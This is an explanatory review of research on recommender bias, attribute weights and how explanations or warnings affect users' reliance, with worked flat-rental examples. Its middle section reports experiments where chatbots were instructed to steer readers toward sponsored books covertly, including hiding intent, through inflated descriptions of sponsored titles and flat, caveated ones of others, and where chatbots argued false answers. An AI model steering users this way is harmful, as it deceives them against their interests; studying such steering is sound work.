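# Do explanations of a recommender's attribute weights or bias help users decide when to rely on it?

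## Attribute weights, bias and the measurement of reliance

A recommender is a system that ranks or picks options for a user, such as flats, hotels, products, films or job candidates. Some recommenders work from ratings and purchase histories, but a chatbot that answers a renter's question with five addresses is also a recommender. Users see only a few of the available options and seldom learn how the system chose them. A renter who gets five plausible addresses cannot tell whether the inventory included a cheaper flat with a shorter commute.

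Explanations of what a recommender favours are usually proposed as a way to help users accept the recommendations that suit them and reject those that suit somebody else. An explanation adds nothing if users have already noticed the bias. It can also fail if they don't understand it, don't believe it or misjudge how large the bias is. Some users will understand and believe it but take the recommended option anyway. To test whether explanations help, researchers need a precise account of what the recommender favours and a way to measure whether people follow its recommendations at the right times.

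### The weighted sum

The simplest precise account is a weighted sum. Each option has a value on each attribute, say from 0 to 10, with higher values better for the user. The recommender multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight₁ × value₁) + (weight₂ × value₂) + …

An attribute weight is how much one attribute, such as price, counts toward the score. Weights usually sum to 1, so each one is a share of the total.

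For example, a user might be choosing between two flats. Flat A is cheap but far from work, and scores 9 for low price and 3 for commute. Flat B costs more but is closer, and scores 5 and 8. The user's weights are 0.4 for price and 0.6 for commute, while the recommender's are 0.7 and 0.3.

| | Low price | Commute | Score with the user's weights | Score with the recommender's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
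| Flat A | 9 | 3 | 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.4 | 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.2 |
| Flat B | 5 | 8 | 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8 | 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.9 |

The recommender ranks A first. A user who chooses A loses 1.4 points on her own scale, even though every fact in the listing is correct and the recommender applied its own formula correctly.

A weight mismatch is a difference between the recommender's weights and the user's own, and it does not always cause harm. If flat A leads by 4 points on price, flat B leads by 5 on commute, and the two weights sum to 1, A wins only when the weight on price exceeds 5/9, or about 0.56. A recommender with a price weight of 0.5 would differ from this user but still recommend B, the flat that the user's own weights favor. The effect of a mismatch therefore depends partly on its size.

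The formula assumes that a high value on one attribute can make up for a low value on another, as *Decision Making of Maximizers and Satisficers Based on Collaborative Explanations* (2018) points out for this kind of additive recommender. The formula doesn't fit the preferences of someone who will not commute for more than an hour at any price, or of someone for whom the first €200 off the rent matters far more than the next €200. The weighted sum is a working approximation of people's preferences, and most talk of "what the system prioritises" implicitly relies on it.

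Bias here means a systematic tilt in recommendations. It can come from a simple mismatch between the system's weights and the user's, as with the flats. It can also come from commercial interest, as when a site that earns commission from certain landlords adds a term for commission to the sum, an attribute to which the user gives no weight. A third source is discrimination, as when a system that ranks job candidates gives weight to race or gender, either directly or through a correlated attribute. All three fit the same formula, but they differ considerably in what the user can do about them and in whether the user is the person harmed.

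A conventional recommender may store its attribute weights in a file that an engineer can read. A language model has no such file, so researchers have to infer its attribute weights from its choices. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) does this with an audit in which a model chooses among hotel profiles. The main part has 3,024 trials, and the estimated weights are those that best account for the choices. Further trials repeat the same profiles with one thing changed. One set reverses the order of the lines on each hotel's card to check whether putting the guest rating first had inflated its weight. If a weight depends on the layout of the card, it is not a fixed property that anyone could disclose once and for all.

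Language models may also not use a weighted sum at all. In *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, Lo (2026), an independent researcher working alone, audited three models using 150 invented New York renter scenarios, each with 120 real listings. Changing one sentence about the renter's priority moved the median recommended rent by $646 a month in the right direction. Yet when the renter said that rent mattered most, the recommended flats still cost $606 a month more than the five cheapest that met every requirement. A user could therefore receive an accurate account of such a system's priorities and still get poor recommendations.

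### How much an explanation discloses

The housing site can tell users a little or a lot about its weights, and how much it discloses matters for the rest of this section.

| What the site discloses | Wording in the two-flat case | What the user can work out |
|---|---|---|
| That a bias exists | "Our ranking may not match your priorities" | That some checking is in order, without knowing which flats to doubt |
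| Its direction | "Our ranking leans towards low prices over short commutes" | That cheap, distant flats may rank too high for her, by an unknown amount |
| The order of the weights | "Price counts most, then commute" | Whether the attributes come in the same order as her own |
| The exact weights | "Price 70%, commute 30%" | The score of each flat, and whether her own weights would change the winner |

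A bias message is a statement in words that the recommender is or may be tilted, with or without the direction. A weight display gives the weights as numbers or bars. Showing only the order of the weights falls between the two, and it can mislead. A user with weights of 0.52 on price and 0.48 on commute has the same order as the recommender, price first. She would still be better off in flat B, by 6.44 to 6.12, because her price weight is below 5/9. From the order alone, she would conclude that the recommender's priorities match hers. Exact weights remove this problem if she can put a number on her own priorities and is willing to do the calculation.

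Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers how the recommender works in general, such as its weights, while a local explanation covers a single recommendation, such as why flat A came first. Under the weighted sum, the natural local explanation lists each attribute's contribution, which is its weight multiplied by the option's value on that attribute. Price contributes 6.3 of flat A's 7.2 points, and commute contributes 0.9.

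People easily confuse a contribution with a weight. For example, flat C is expensive but next door to the office, so it is rated 2 for price and 9 for commute. Its overall score is 1.4 + 2.7 = 4.1, and a local explanation would correctly give the commute as the main reason for that score. A user who concludes that the recommender gives commute the most weight in general would be wrong, since it weights price more than twice as heavily. The explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what drove the score, but it still leaves this user with a false impression of the recommender as a whole.

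### Measuring reliance

Reliance means following a system's recommendation when making a choice, while trust is an attitude towards the system. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice, that a person may distrust a system but still have to rely on it. Users' reports of lower trust on a questionnaire after a message about the recommender's bias are therefore weak evidence that they chose differently.

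Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define the level of reliance as a conditional probability:

reliance = Pr(final choice is the AI's option, given that the AI's option differs from the person's own)

A measure of reliance should count only cases where the user initially disagreed with the system. If she would have picked flat A anyway and the site recommends flat A, her choice does not show whether the recommendation influenced her. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) includes both the agreement fraction, which is the share of all decisions that match the system's and so counts such cases, and the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the system's choice.

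Neither fraction distinguishes good advice from bad. What matters to the user is calibrated reliance: following the recommendations that serve her and rejecting those that do not. Over-reliance is following bad recommendations, and under-reliance is rejecting good ones. Raees and Papangelis credit Schemmer and colleagues with the pair of measures, introduced in 2023, that about half of the reviewed studies now use. The procedure has two steps. A participant chooses alone, then sees the advice and chooses again. The experimenter sets aside every case in which the first choice and the advice coincide, or in which both are wrong, and computes two shares from the rest:

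relative AI reliance = cases in which the user switches to the right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first choice and right advice

relative self-reliance = cases in which the user keeps the right first choice ÷ all cases with a right first choice and wrong advice

Both measures equal 1 for a user who always changes her mind when she should and never otherwise. They require an initial choice, but people who ask a chatbot for a flat do not normally commit to one beforehand, and doing so may make them stick to it. When only one of a hundred flats is best, the first choice and the advice will often both be wrong. The calculation leaves out such cases, so the measures suit choices between a few options.

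An example with invented counts shows why an experiment needs both shares. Participants' first choices differ from the advice in 100 cases. In 50 of them the advice is right and the first choice is wrong, and in the other 50 the first choice is right and the advice is wrong. Without an explanation, participants follow the advice 70 times. With either of two different bias messages, they follow it 50 times.

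| | Switches to right advice (of 50) | Keeps right first choice (of 50) | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Overall reliance | Right final choices (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 40 | 20 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 70% | 60 |
| Message X | 30 | 30 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 50% | 60 |
| Message Y | 40 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% | 80 |

Message X led people to reject ten more bad recommendations and ten more good ones, so they made as many right choices as before. Message Y led them to reject twenty more bad recommendations and no additional good ones. An experimenter who recorded only how often people switched would see the same drop from 70% to 50% in both cases and might conclude that both messages had worked.

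A general fall in reliance can still improve users' choices. If the advice had been wrong in 80 of the 100 disagreements, the switching rates under message X would have raised the number of right choices from 48 to 60. But that gain depends on how often the advice is wrong. With a better recommender, the same wariness will lead the same users to make fewer right choices.

Guo and colleagues measure the two effects as separate losses in performance. They compare participants' performance with that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, and with that of an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the participants did. The difference between the two ideals is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little. The difference between the second ideal and the participants is the loss from poor discrimination, meaning following the AI in the wrong cases.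 They express both losses as a share of what the first ideal decision-maker gains over the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or never following it.

In the invented experiment, an ideal decision-maker who could always tell right advice from wrong would make 100 right choices, against 50 under either fixed policy, so the possible gain is 50. If she had to follow the AI 70 times, as participants do without a message, she could make at most 80 right choices. Participants without a message therefore lose 20/50 = 0.4 of the possible gain to the wrong level of reliance and another 0.4 to poor discrimination. Message X brings reliance to its ideal level, but the total loss is still 0.8, all of it from poor discrimination. Message Y reduces the total loss to 0.4.

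Guo and colleagues' approach also distinguishes large mistakes from small ones because it measures losses in payoff, whereas the two shares count every mistake equally. In the choice between the flats, a user with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 loses 1.4 points by taking flat A, while a user with weights of 0.52 and 0.48 loses 0.32.

In experiments, explanations seem to shift how much people rely on advice overall more than they help people tell correct advice from incorrect. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, an online experiment in which 126 people classified images, explanations shown with confidence scores raised relative self-reliance and lowered relative AI reliance. The shift can also go the other way. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but these gains don't establish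 that participants judged the advice better. They overrode incorrect advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance, and the effect of explanations on following the advice did not differ detectably between correct and incorrect advice.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) use the same distinction from signal detection theory, between sensitivity (how well a person tells a signal from noise) and criterion (how much evidence the person wants before saying yes). They asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, with or without help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. A recommendation alone lowered the criterion by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Neither sensitivity nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups. The task was very different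 from renting a flat, and the study tested only one kind of explanation. Still, the result is a reason to check whether an explanation improves people's judgement or only changes how much evidence they want before saying yes.

### What counts as a right choice

Every measure above requires someone to decide which advice was right. This is easy in the word puzzle. For the flats, A is the wrong choice only because this user's weight on price is below 5/9, and the listing does not include that weight. Raees and Papangelis find that researchers have developed these measures mostly on classification tasks with a fixed answer.

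Benk and Sokol (2026) take the objection further in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They argue that calibration requires an oracle that can judge whether advice is correct and a stable reference point to judge it against. People often work out what they want while deciding, and an AI that takes part may change the preferences they would use to assess it. They direct this criticism at Guo and colleagues, among others, whose framework they think works only once the decision problem is settled. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not test it with an experiment. A choice between listed flats with known rents and commutes is more settled than most of the decisions they have in mind, but the weights a user gives those attributes are not settled.

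There is some evidence that advice affects choices of this kind. In *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias* (2023), 129 participants chose a film to watch from three recommendations, and slanting the explanations changed which films they picked. A changed pick doesn't show whether the person now wants something different or was talked into something she will regret, and neutral explanations also had some unexpected effects. People also misjudge what influenced them. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of product pages with both AI summaries and user reviews, participants ranked the AI summary as more influential than the reviews in 15.6% of observations, but it actually had the larger influence in 27 to 28%. Asking users afterwards whether a recommendation suited them is therefore a doubtful way to find out.

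Experimenters can get around this problem in a few ways, each with drawbacks. The tidiest is to assign preferences. Participants either choose for a fictional client with stated weights or receive a bonus computed from weights the experimenter gives them. The experimenter can then calculate which flat is best, set the mismatch to any size, and apply both reliance measures without difficulty. However, participants do not have to live in the flat they choose. They also know their assigned priorities as exact numbers, which real users do not, so an explanation in exact numbers may look more useful in the laboratory than it would be outside.

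The alternative is to elicit the participants' own preferences first. In the hotel part of *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), participants choose the facilities they want, such as a pool, a bar and a restaurant, and rank them. A ranking does not always determine the best option, as the user with weights of 0.52 and 0.48 shows. It is also unclear whether people have stable weights that could be measured more finely. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) examines this question for people's ratings of AI responses. It considers several explanations for a gap between stated importance and the weights implicit in ratings, including that the weights vary with the request, so no single summary could represent them.

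Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured people's values with unusual care, but their results show how far such measurements can be from settling which advice is right for a person. Their 121 participants completed a standard 21-item values questionnaire. The researchers used the scores to work out which side of each of eight everyday dilemmas a person's values favoured, and built three chatbot advisors around the answer. Asked which advisor they would consult, participants most often (40% of selections) chose the one that argued from their own values to the opposite decision. They chose it 8.3 percentage points more often than the advisor that matched both their values and the decision those values favoured. Choosing whom to consult is different from following the advice, and people may simply want to hear the other side. But a researcher who scored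 advice as right only when it agreed with the measured values would have marked the most popular advisor wrong every time.

Other studies avoid preferences and use a task with a known answer. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, helped by an AI that had learned either from balanced data or from data with too many dengue cases. The bias was real and the correct diagnoses were known, so the researchers could compute both reliance measures. They found that the imbalance disrupted participants' calibration. The study doesn't show whether people respond to biased priorities as they do to a biased diagnosis. Priorities, unlike diagnoses, have no fixed right answer, and a user who learns that a site favours cheap flats may decide that a cheap flat is a reasonable choice.

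We can judge some recommendations without knowing the user's weights. Lo calls a recommended flat strictly dominated if another in the same pool is cheaper, has a shorter commute and has at least as many bedrooms. A renter who cares only about those three attributes should prefer the other flat, whatever her weights. In the New York audit, 39.0% of recommended flats were strictly dominated, compared with 55.1% of random picks, and the better flat was typically $900 a month cheaper. The rate depends heavily on how many suitable flats are in the pool (it ranged from 17.6% to 51.1% as Lo varied the pool), and it doesn't account for anything else a renter might value. The test also can't determine which of the two flats, A or B, the site should have recommended. A is cheaper and B is closer, so neither dominates the other, and the answer depends on the user's own weights.

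## How well users notice a biased recommender without an explanation

An explanation of bias is useful only to the extent that users would have missed the bias without it. Researchers have tested whether people notice bias within one shopping session, with only the recommendations to judge by, and whether they learn from repeated good or bad advice.

### Sponsored books in search results and chat

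*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, expecting to receive it. A random fifth of the books on display counted as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest. If the system did not influence people, they should pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time, and any excess measures how much the system steered them.

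One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. Everyone else talked to a chatbot, which ran on one of five language models and showed five books at a time. For some participants, the chatbot only placed the sponsored book first. For others, the researchers instructed it to persuade people to choose that book without disclosure, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, or while trying to hide its intent. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. The 399 who said yes then picked the titles they thought the system had favoured.

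| | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Share of the titles they named that were sponsored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% |
| Chat, undisclosed persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% |
| Chat, persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% |
| Chat, persuasion with hidden intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% |

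When the chatbot promoted sponsored books without disclosing it, participants chose them 41 percentage points more often than chance, but only 22.3% of participants reported bias. Even if the chatbot had influenced the choice of everyone who reported bias, about 19 in every 100 participants chose a sponsored book because of the chatbot and did not report bias. The results did not differ significantly between the five language models.

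The search group provides a baseline for the low rates of reported bias. Its members chose sponsored books at close to the chance rate, so there was little influence to notice. About one in ten reported bias anyway, but the titles they named were sponsored only slightly more often than random guesses would be. Most users missed the chatbot's undisclosed persuasion, but those who reported bias were much more accurate, with 80.1% of the titles they named being sponsored.

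The chatbots did much of their steering through how they described the unsponsored books. When they persuaded users without disclosing it, their descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer, and nearly all of these descriptions used superlatives or emotional language. The chatbots were also far more likely to attach caveats to the unsponsored books or to describe them flatly and minimally. Those two tactics were most strongly associated with participants choosing the sponsored title, but the link may not be causal because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. A reader who sees a dull description of an unfamiliar book has no reason to suspect that the chatbot could have made the book sound better.

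When the researchers told the chatbots to hide their intent, the gap in length shrank to 29 words and the difference in flat descriptions almost disappeared. Participants still chose sponsored books at twice the rate expected by chance. The rate of reported bias fell to 14.6%, not significantly different from the rate in the search group.

Salvi and colleagues found that 55.5% of participants who saw the warning and labels still chose a sponsored book, 5.7 percentage points fewer than without disclosure. The difference was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so disclosure may have had a moderate effect that the study was too small to detect. The two groups also came from separate experiments, which took place two weeks apart.

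Surprisingly, 60% of the people who were shown labels said they had noticed no bias. The researchers suggest that participants registered the label without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments. Some may also have noticed the promotion but not thought of it as bias, since the shop was open about it. In the groups without labels, a "no" could similarly mean that the user saw nothing unusual, or that they saw enthusiasm and took it for ordinary salesmanship.

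Dissatisfaction with their books did not make participants suspicious either. Their confidence that the book suited them was nearly the same in every group, at about 3.8 out of 5. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the book, 37.6% of those who had faced undisclosed persuasion kept the book, compared with 33.1% in the search group, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers then revealed which titles were sponsored and repeated the offer. Of the roughly 150 people who had kept their book after undisclosed persuasion, 26 now took the dollar. The share of participants keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points overall, and it fell just as much among those who had seen the sponsorship labels all along.

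Most participants who had kept their book still kept it after learning about the steering. That may have been sensible, since a sponsored book was as likely to suit them as any other. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether steering harms people, though it is a good one of whether they notice it.

Bo Xiao and Izak Benbasat's 2018 study found that shoppers who got biased recommendations based on their own search were largely unaware of the bias, according to UBC's announcement of the results, *Personalized online product recommendations may be more deceptive than they seem*. These shoppers ended up with lower-quality products and felt more confident in their choice. Shoppers who entered no search criteria and saw biased recommendations presented as popular products were more likely to look beyond the first few pages. The announcement does not include the size of these effects.

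Benbasat suggests that people search less because personalisation makes them feel they are deciding efficiently. If he is right, personalisation also makes shoppers less likely to notice that recommendations are biased, because they usually find out that a better product exists by looking for one.

### Learning from a series of advice

Users who miss a recommender's bias at first might notice it after several purchases. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this kind of learning with factual questions. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, usually a chatbot, for up to five minutes each.

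The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for and allowed it to say false things. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, so switching answers on that question counts as reliance. Only some groups saw the right answer after each conversation.

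| Experiment | Saw the right answers | Average confidence in own fifth answer | Switched: advisor right on all four | Switched: advisor right on two | Switched: advisor wrong on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, chatbot | Yes | 95% | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, chatbot | No | 95% | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, chatbot | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | not tested |

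People who received feedback relied less on a bad advisor after four questions. Without feedback, an advisor that had always been wrong was about as persuasive as one that had always been right (the difference between 48% and 38% could be due to chance). The third experiment is the most convincing because the researchers assigned feedback at random and chose a fifth question that each participant had answered correctly, so every switch was over-reliance.

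Feedback didn't make people fully cautious either. In the first experiment, where participants were unsure of their own answer to the fifth question, 61% sided with an advisor they had just seen fail four times in a row.

Participants also relied on the chatbot before they had seen whether it was accurate. In the fourth experiment, which compared chatbots with human advisors, participants who disagreed with the chatbot on the first question adopted its answer 83% of the time. After four correct answers in a row, the rate was 90%, which was not a reliable increase. The corresponding rates for human advisors were 50% and 51%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and that people lose it only when they see evidence of errors. This means that new users of a recommender with a hidden bias start out relying on it and need a reason to stop.

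People's opinions of the advisor were sometimes more accurate than their behaviour. In the second experiment, participants had no feedback and rated how often the advisor had said incorrect things on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, they gave 3.0 to the advisor that was always right and 4.0 to the one that was always wrong, yet they followed the two equally often. Their ratings were still crude, since the advisor that was right half the time also got 4.0. In the third experiment, participants' estimates of how often the advisor erred tracked its record only when they had feedback, although those without feedback did rate the bad advisor as more deceptive. Even with feedback, 61% of participants in the first experiment followed the consistently wrong advisor on the fifth question, and participants then gave it only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability. They gave these ratings at the end of the session,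 though, and may have based them partly on how often they had followed the advisor.

Participants could reject bad advice without becoming more wary of its source. During the first four questions of the third experiment, people without feedback who disagreed with the chatbot adopted its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. By the fifth question, this experience had not made them any more wary of the bad advisor. Across the experiments, people's resistance to false claims depended on how sure they were to begin with. Among participants who were 50% confident in their own answer, the chatbot was about equally persuasive whether it argued for the true answer or a false one. Among those who were 90% confident, it was about 17 points more persuasive when it argued for the true answer.

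Similarly, a renter who is certain she can't stand an hour's commute will turn down a distant flat, but she may not infer that the site favours distant flats and then check its other suggestions more carefully.

She may also misread the cause of a bad recommendation. In the first experiment, participants rated how likely it was that the consistently wrong advisor's false statements were honest errors, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to mislead them. The averages were 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7, so they could not tell which was true. If she puts a bad recommendation down to random error, she has no reason to expect the next one to be skewed the same way, even though a recommender that favours certain landlords will keep favouring them.

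These experiments differ from shopping in that the questions had right answers, participants earned nothing for getting them right, and most participants were students. An advisor that is always wrong should also be easier to detect than a biased recommender, which will often suggest something good.

von Felten and colleagues tested a bias of that less obvious kind in their diagnosis experiment. Each participant judged 60 cases with the AI trained on balanced data and 60 with the biased one. The researchers selected the cases so that each AI was right exactly half the time. Only the direction of the advice differed, with the biased AI leaning towards dengue, which the instructions described as very rare in Europe. The procedure had no step in which participants learned the correct diagnosis.

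Participants kept more of their correct first diagnoses when the advice was wrong with the biased AI than with the balanced one, and relative self-reliance rose from 0.58 to 0.75. But they also rejected far more correct advice, and relative AI reliance fell from 0.55 to 0.12. If right and wrong advice had been equally common when the AI disagreed with their first diagnoses, they would have made fewer correct final choices with the biased AI (43.5 in every 100 such cases) than with the balanced one (56.5).

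The researchers take this as a sign that participants noticed the bias and stopped relying on the AI. The reliance scores also fit another explanation, that participants never judged the AI and just didn't believe that so many patients had a very rare disease.

Participants' own judgement moved towards the biased AI's advice even as they rejected it. Over the 60 cases with that AI, the diagnoses they made before seeing its advice on each case shifted towards dengue. With the balanced AI, they shifted slightly away from dengue. The researchers added this analysis after registering their plan, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it is, a renter who distrusts a housing site could still come to think of long commutes as normal after scrolling through enough distant flats.

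### Why shopping and hiring provide so little feedback

Jones and colleagues provided prompt, clear feedback, which they expect is rare outside the laboratory. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, which makes errors hard to spot. The consequences of advice about money or careers may arrive months later and depend on much besides the advice, and some questions never get a definite answer.

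Bias is also hard to notice in shopping because the buyer experiences only the option she chose. After a year in a flat, a renter may have learned that the commute is tiring, but not that the site had a closer flat and ranked it lower. To find that out, she would have to compare her flat with others before signing, by looking through listings the site did not recommend. That search would sometimes be enough, because many of the flats recommended in Lo's New York audit were strictly dominated, and a renter who came across the better flat could see the problem at once.

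Repeated purchases don't help users much in noticing a small bias. If a reader bought 100 books from a chatbot that only lists sponsored titles first, and responded as the participants in the e-book experiment did, she would buy about 27 sponsored books instead of 20. Chance alone would typically shift that number by about 4. To suspect bias, she would also have to know which books were sponsored. Salvi and colleagues could detect the effect because they knew which books were sponsored and had data on 403 people's choices.

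In hiring, the feedback can be misleading as well as scarce. A manager who uses a recommender to draw up shortlists sees how the people she hires perform, but not how the rejected candidates would have performed. If the system marks women down, the women who make the shortlist had to meet a higher standard than the men, and they may do very well. The manager could easily take their success as proof that the system picks good candidates.

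## Telling users in words that a recommender is biased

If a renter won't learn from experience that a housing site favours low rent over a short commute, the site could tell her in a sentence. A bias message like this takes little effort to add, and she can understand it without knowing about weights. She might then look more carefully at the distant flats, or she might come to distrust everything on the site, including the flats that suit her.

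### What a direct test would need

In a clean test, the experimenter would measure or assign each participant's attribute weights and give the recommender different ones, so that some recommendations were the participant's best option and others were not. A random half of the participants would read a message about the mismatch. The experimenter would then compare how much the two halves relied on good recommendations and, separately, on bad ones.

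No published experiment appears to have all of these parts. The nearest is *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), in which participants from India and the US wrote with suggestions from an AI. One group saw nothing about the AI's values, a second saw its values, and a third saw them next to their own. According to the title, people relied on the AI less when they saw its values.

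A clean test would measure both how much people rely on the recommender and whether their choices improve. The invented messages X and Y lowered reliance equally, but only Y improved people's choices. A writer whose values match the AI's has no reason to accept fewer of its suggestions, and an experimenter can seldom score a suggested sentence as right or wrong. Other experiments leave out different parts of the test. Some measure whether people detect bias but not what they choose, and others use factual errors instead of a mismatch in priorities.

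### Better detection or more suspicion

Some shopping tools that recommend products based on a customer's stated or inferred needs are biased to serve the merchant rather than the customer. *Designing Warning Messages for Detecting Biased Online Product Recommendations* (Xiao and Benbasat, 2015) reports an online experiment on whether warning messages helped shoppers recognise the biased tools. Some messages included advice on how to check for bias, and some of that advice stressed what shoppers could lose by ignoring it.

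Benk and Miller drew on signal detection theory, with bias as the signal. A shopper scores a hit when she calls a biased recommender biased, and a false alarm when she calls an unbiased one biased. The hit and false-alarm rates determine shoppers' sensitivity to bias and their response threshold, which Benk and Miller call the criterion.

The standard formulas are:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

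threshold = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Invented rates show how the two quantities can come apart:

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 30% | 10% | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Warning alone | 50% | 22% | 0.77 | 0.39 |
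| Warning with advice on checking | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 |

With the warning alone, these shoppers catch many more biased recommenders because they are readier to say "biased", but they are hardly better at telling biased recommenders from unbiased ones. When the warning also includes advice on checking, they catch just as many biased recommenders and accuse fewer unbiased ones than they did before any warning.

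Xiao and Benbasat found that a simple warning made users more likely to detect biased recommendations, but also more likely to judge unbiased ones as biased. When the warning included advice on how to check for bias, users detected more biased recommendations and misjudged fewer unbiased ones, particularly when the advice stressed what they could lose by not following it.

The warning with advice produced more hits and fewer false alarms. A change in shoppers' threshold for calling a recommender biased would have moved both rates in the same direction, so shoppers who received the advice must have become better at telling biased recommenders from unbiased ones. The simple warning raised both rates, so it may only have made shoppers more suspicious, although it could also have made them somewhat better at telling the two apart.

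The harm from the extra false alarms depends on how common bias is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 shoppers use a biased recommender, and the invented rates above apply. The warning alone then adds 20 hits and 108 false alarms. Of the shoppers who report bias, one in five is right with the warning alone, compared with one in four with no warning and just over half with advice on checking. The simple warning would look much better if most recommenders were biased, because few shoppers would be using an unbiased one and could raise a false alarm.

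Advice probably helps because it gives the shopper something to look for. A housing site could tell a renter to sort all the listings by commute and check whether the nearest affordable flats are missing from her recommendations. If her recommendations include them, she has some reason to trust the ranking again. A warning that the ranking may be biased, without such advice, gives her no way to test it. UBC also reports that shoppers who did no further research on a site's recommendations were more likely to be misled, even when the site had warned them to. That comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because shoppers who do more research may also differ in other ways.

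People who are told they are biased have a similar problem. In *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (2024), one group received only a numerical score for how unfair their decisions were, and many said they didn't know how to change their decisions. Another group also received guidance on decision criteria, and only 4 of the 49 people in it accepted the criteria but couldn't apply them.

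Xiao and Benbasat's main result is about whether shoppers detect bias. A shopper who detects it still has to decide what to buy. She may take the recommended product anyway because it is good enough or because checking the alternatives is tedious, or she may reject a product that would have suited her.

### Warnings about an AI whose errors people can see

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, measured decisions separately for right and wrong advice. Participants imagined they were clinicians and classified pictures of tissue containing dark and light cells. The more common colour determined whether the patient had an invented disease. Everyone first had to pass a practice round.

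Participants then classified 60 samples, each shown with an AI's recommendation. The AI was wrong on all ten samples with one mix of colours, such as 40% dark and 60% light cells, and right on the other 50. Afterwards, participants classified 25 more samples without the AI.

In the first experiment, 175 students read a short description of the AI. One group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third received no figure. In the second experiment, 198 people recruited online read that AI can help reduce human error. About half also read that AI systems are not infallible and that "they can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations".

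The most useful comparison is between the samples the AI got wrong and their colour-reversed counterparts, which it got right. Both are equally close calls. The figures for the second experiment are averages over two versions of the task.

| | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on the mirror image, where the AI was right | Errors on the first type of sample after the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
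| Experiment 1, no figure | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| Experiment 1, "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Experiment 1, "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Experiment 2, no warning | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| Experiment 2, general warning | 17% | 6% | 14% |

In the second experiment, the general warning nearly halved the errors participants made by following bad advice, and they did no worse when the advice was good, a pattern consistent with calibrated reliance. The overall difference between warned and unwarned participants was statistically significant.

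The first experiment's results are less clear. Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the AI's errors works better than stressing its accuracy, but the difference between the groups given those two messages was far from significant. The only reliable difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no figure, and it appeared only in the second half of the trials with the AI.

Xiao and Benbasat's simple warning led to more false alarms, but the warnings here had no such drawback, most likely because these participants could check the advice by looking at the picture. They made almost no mistakes on clear samples, where rejecting good advice would have meant misreading a picture they could easily read. A renter can check a recommended flat's rent and commute in the same way, but not whether the site left out a better flat, so a general warning may help her less and make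 her more suspicious of good recommendations.

The warning also seems to have worked without improving people's estimates of how often the AI was wrong. In the first experiment, its error rate was 16.7%. Participants who were given no figure estimated 22%, while those who had read "20% wrong" estimated 27% and those who had read "80% correct" estimated 35%. Yet the participants without a figure followed the AI's bad advice most often, failing to use their fairly accurate estimate when judging individual samples. A warning may help mainly by prompting people to examine the samples themselves.

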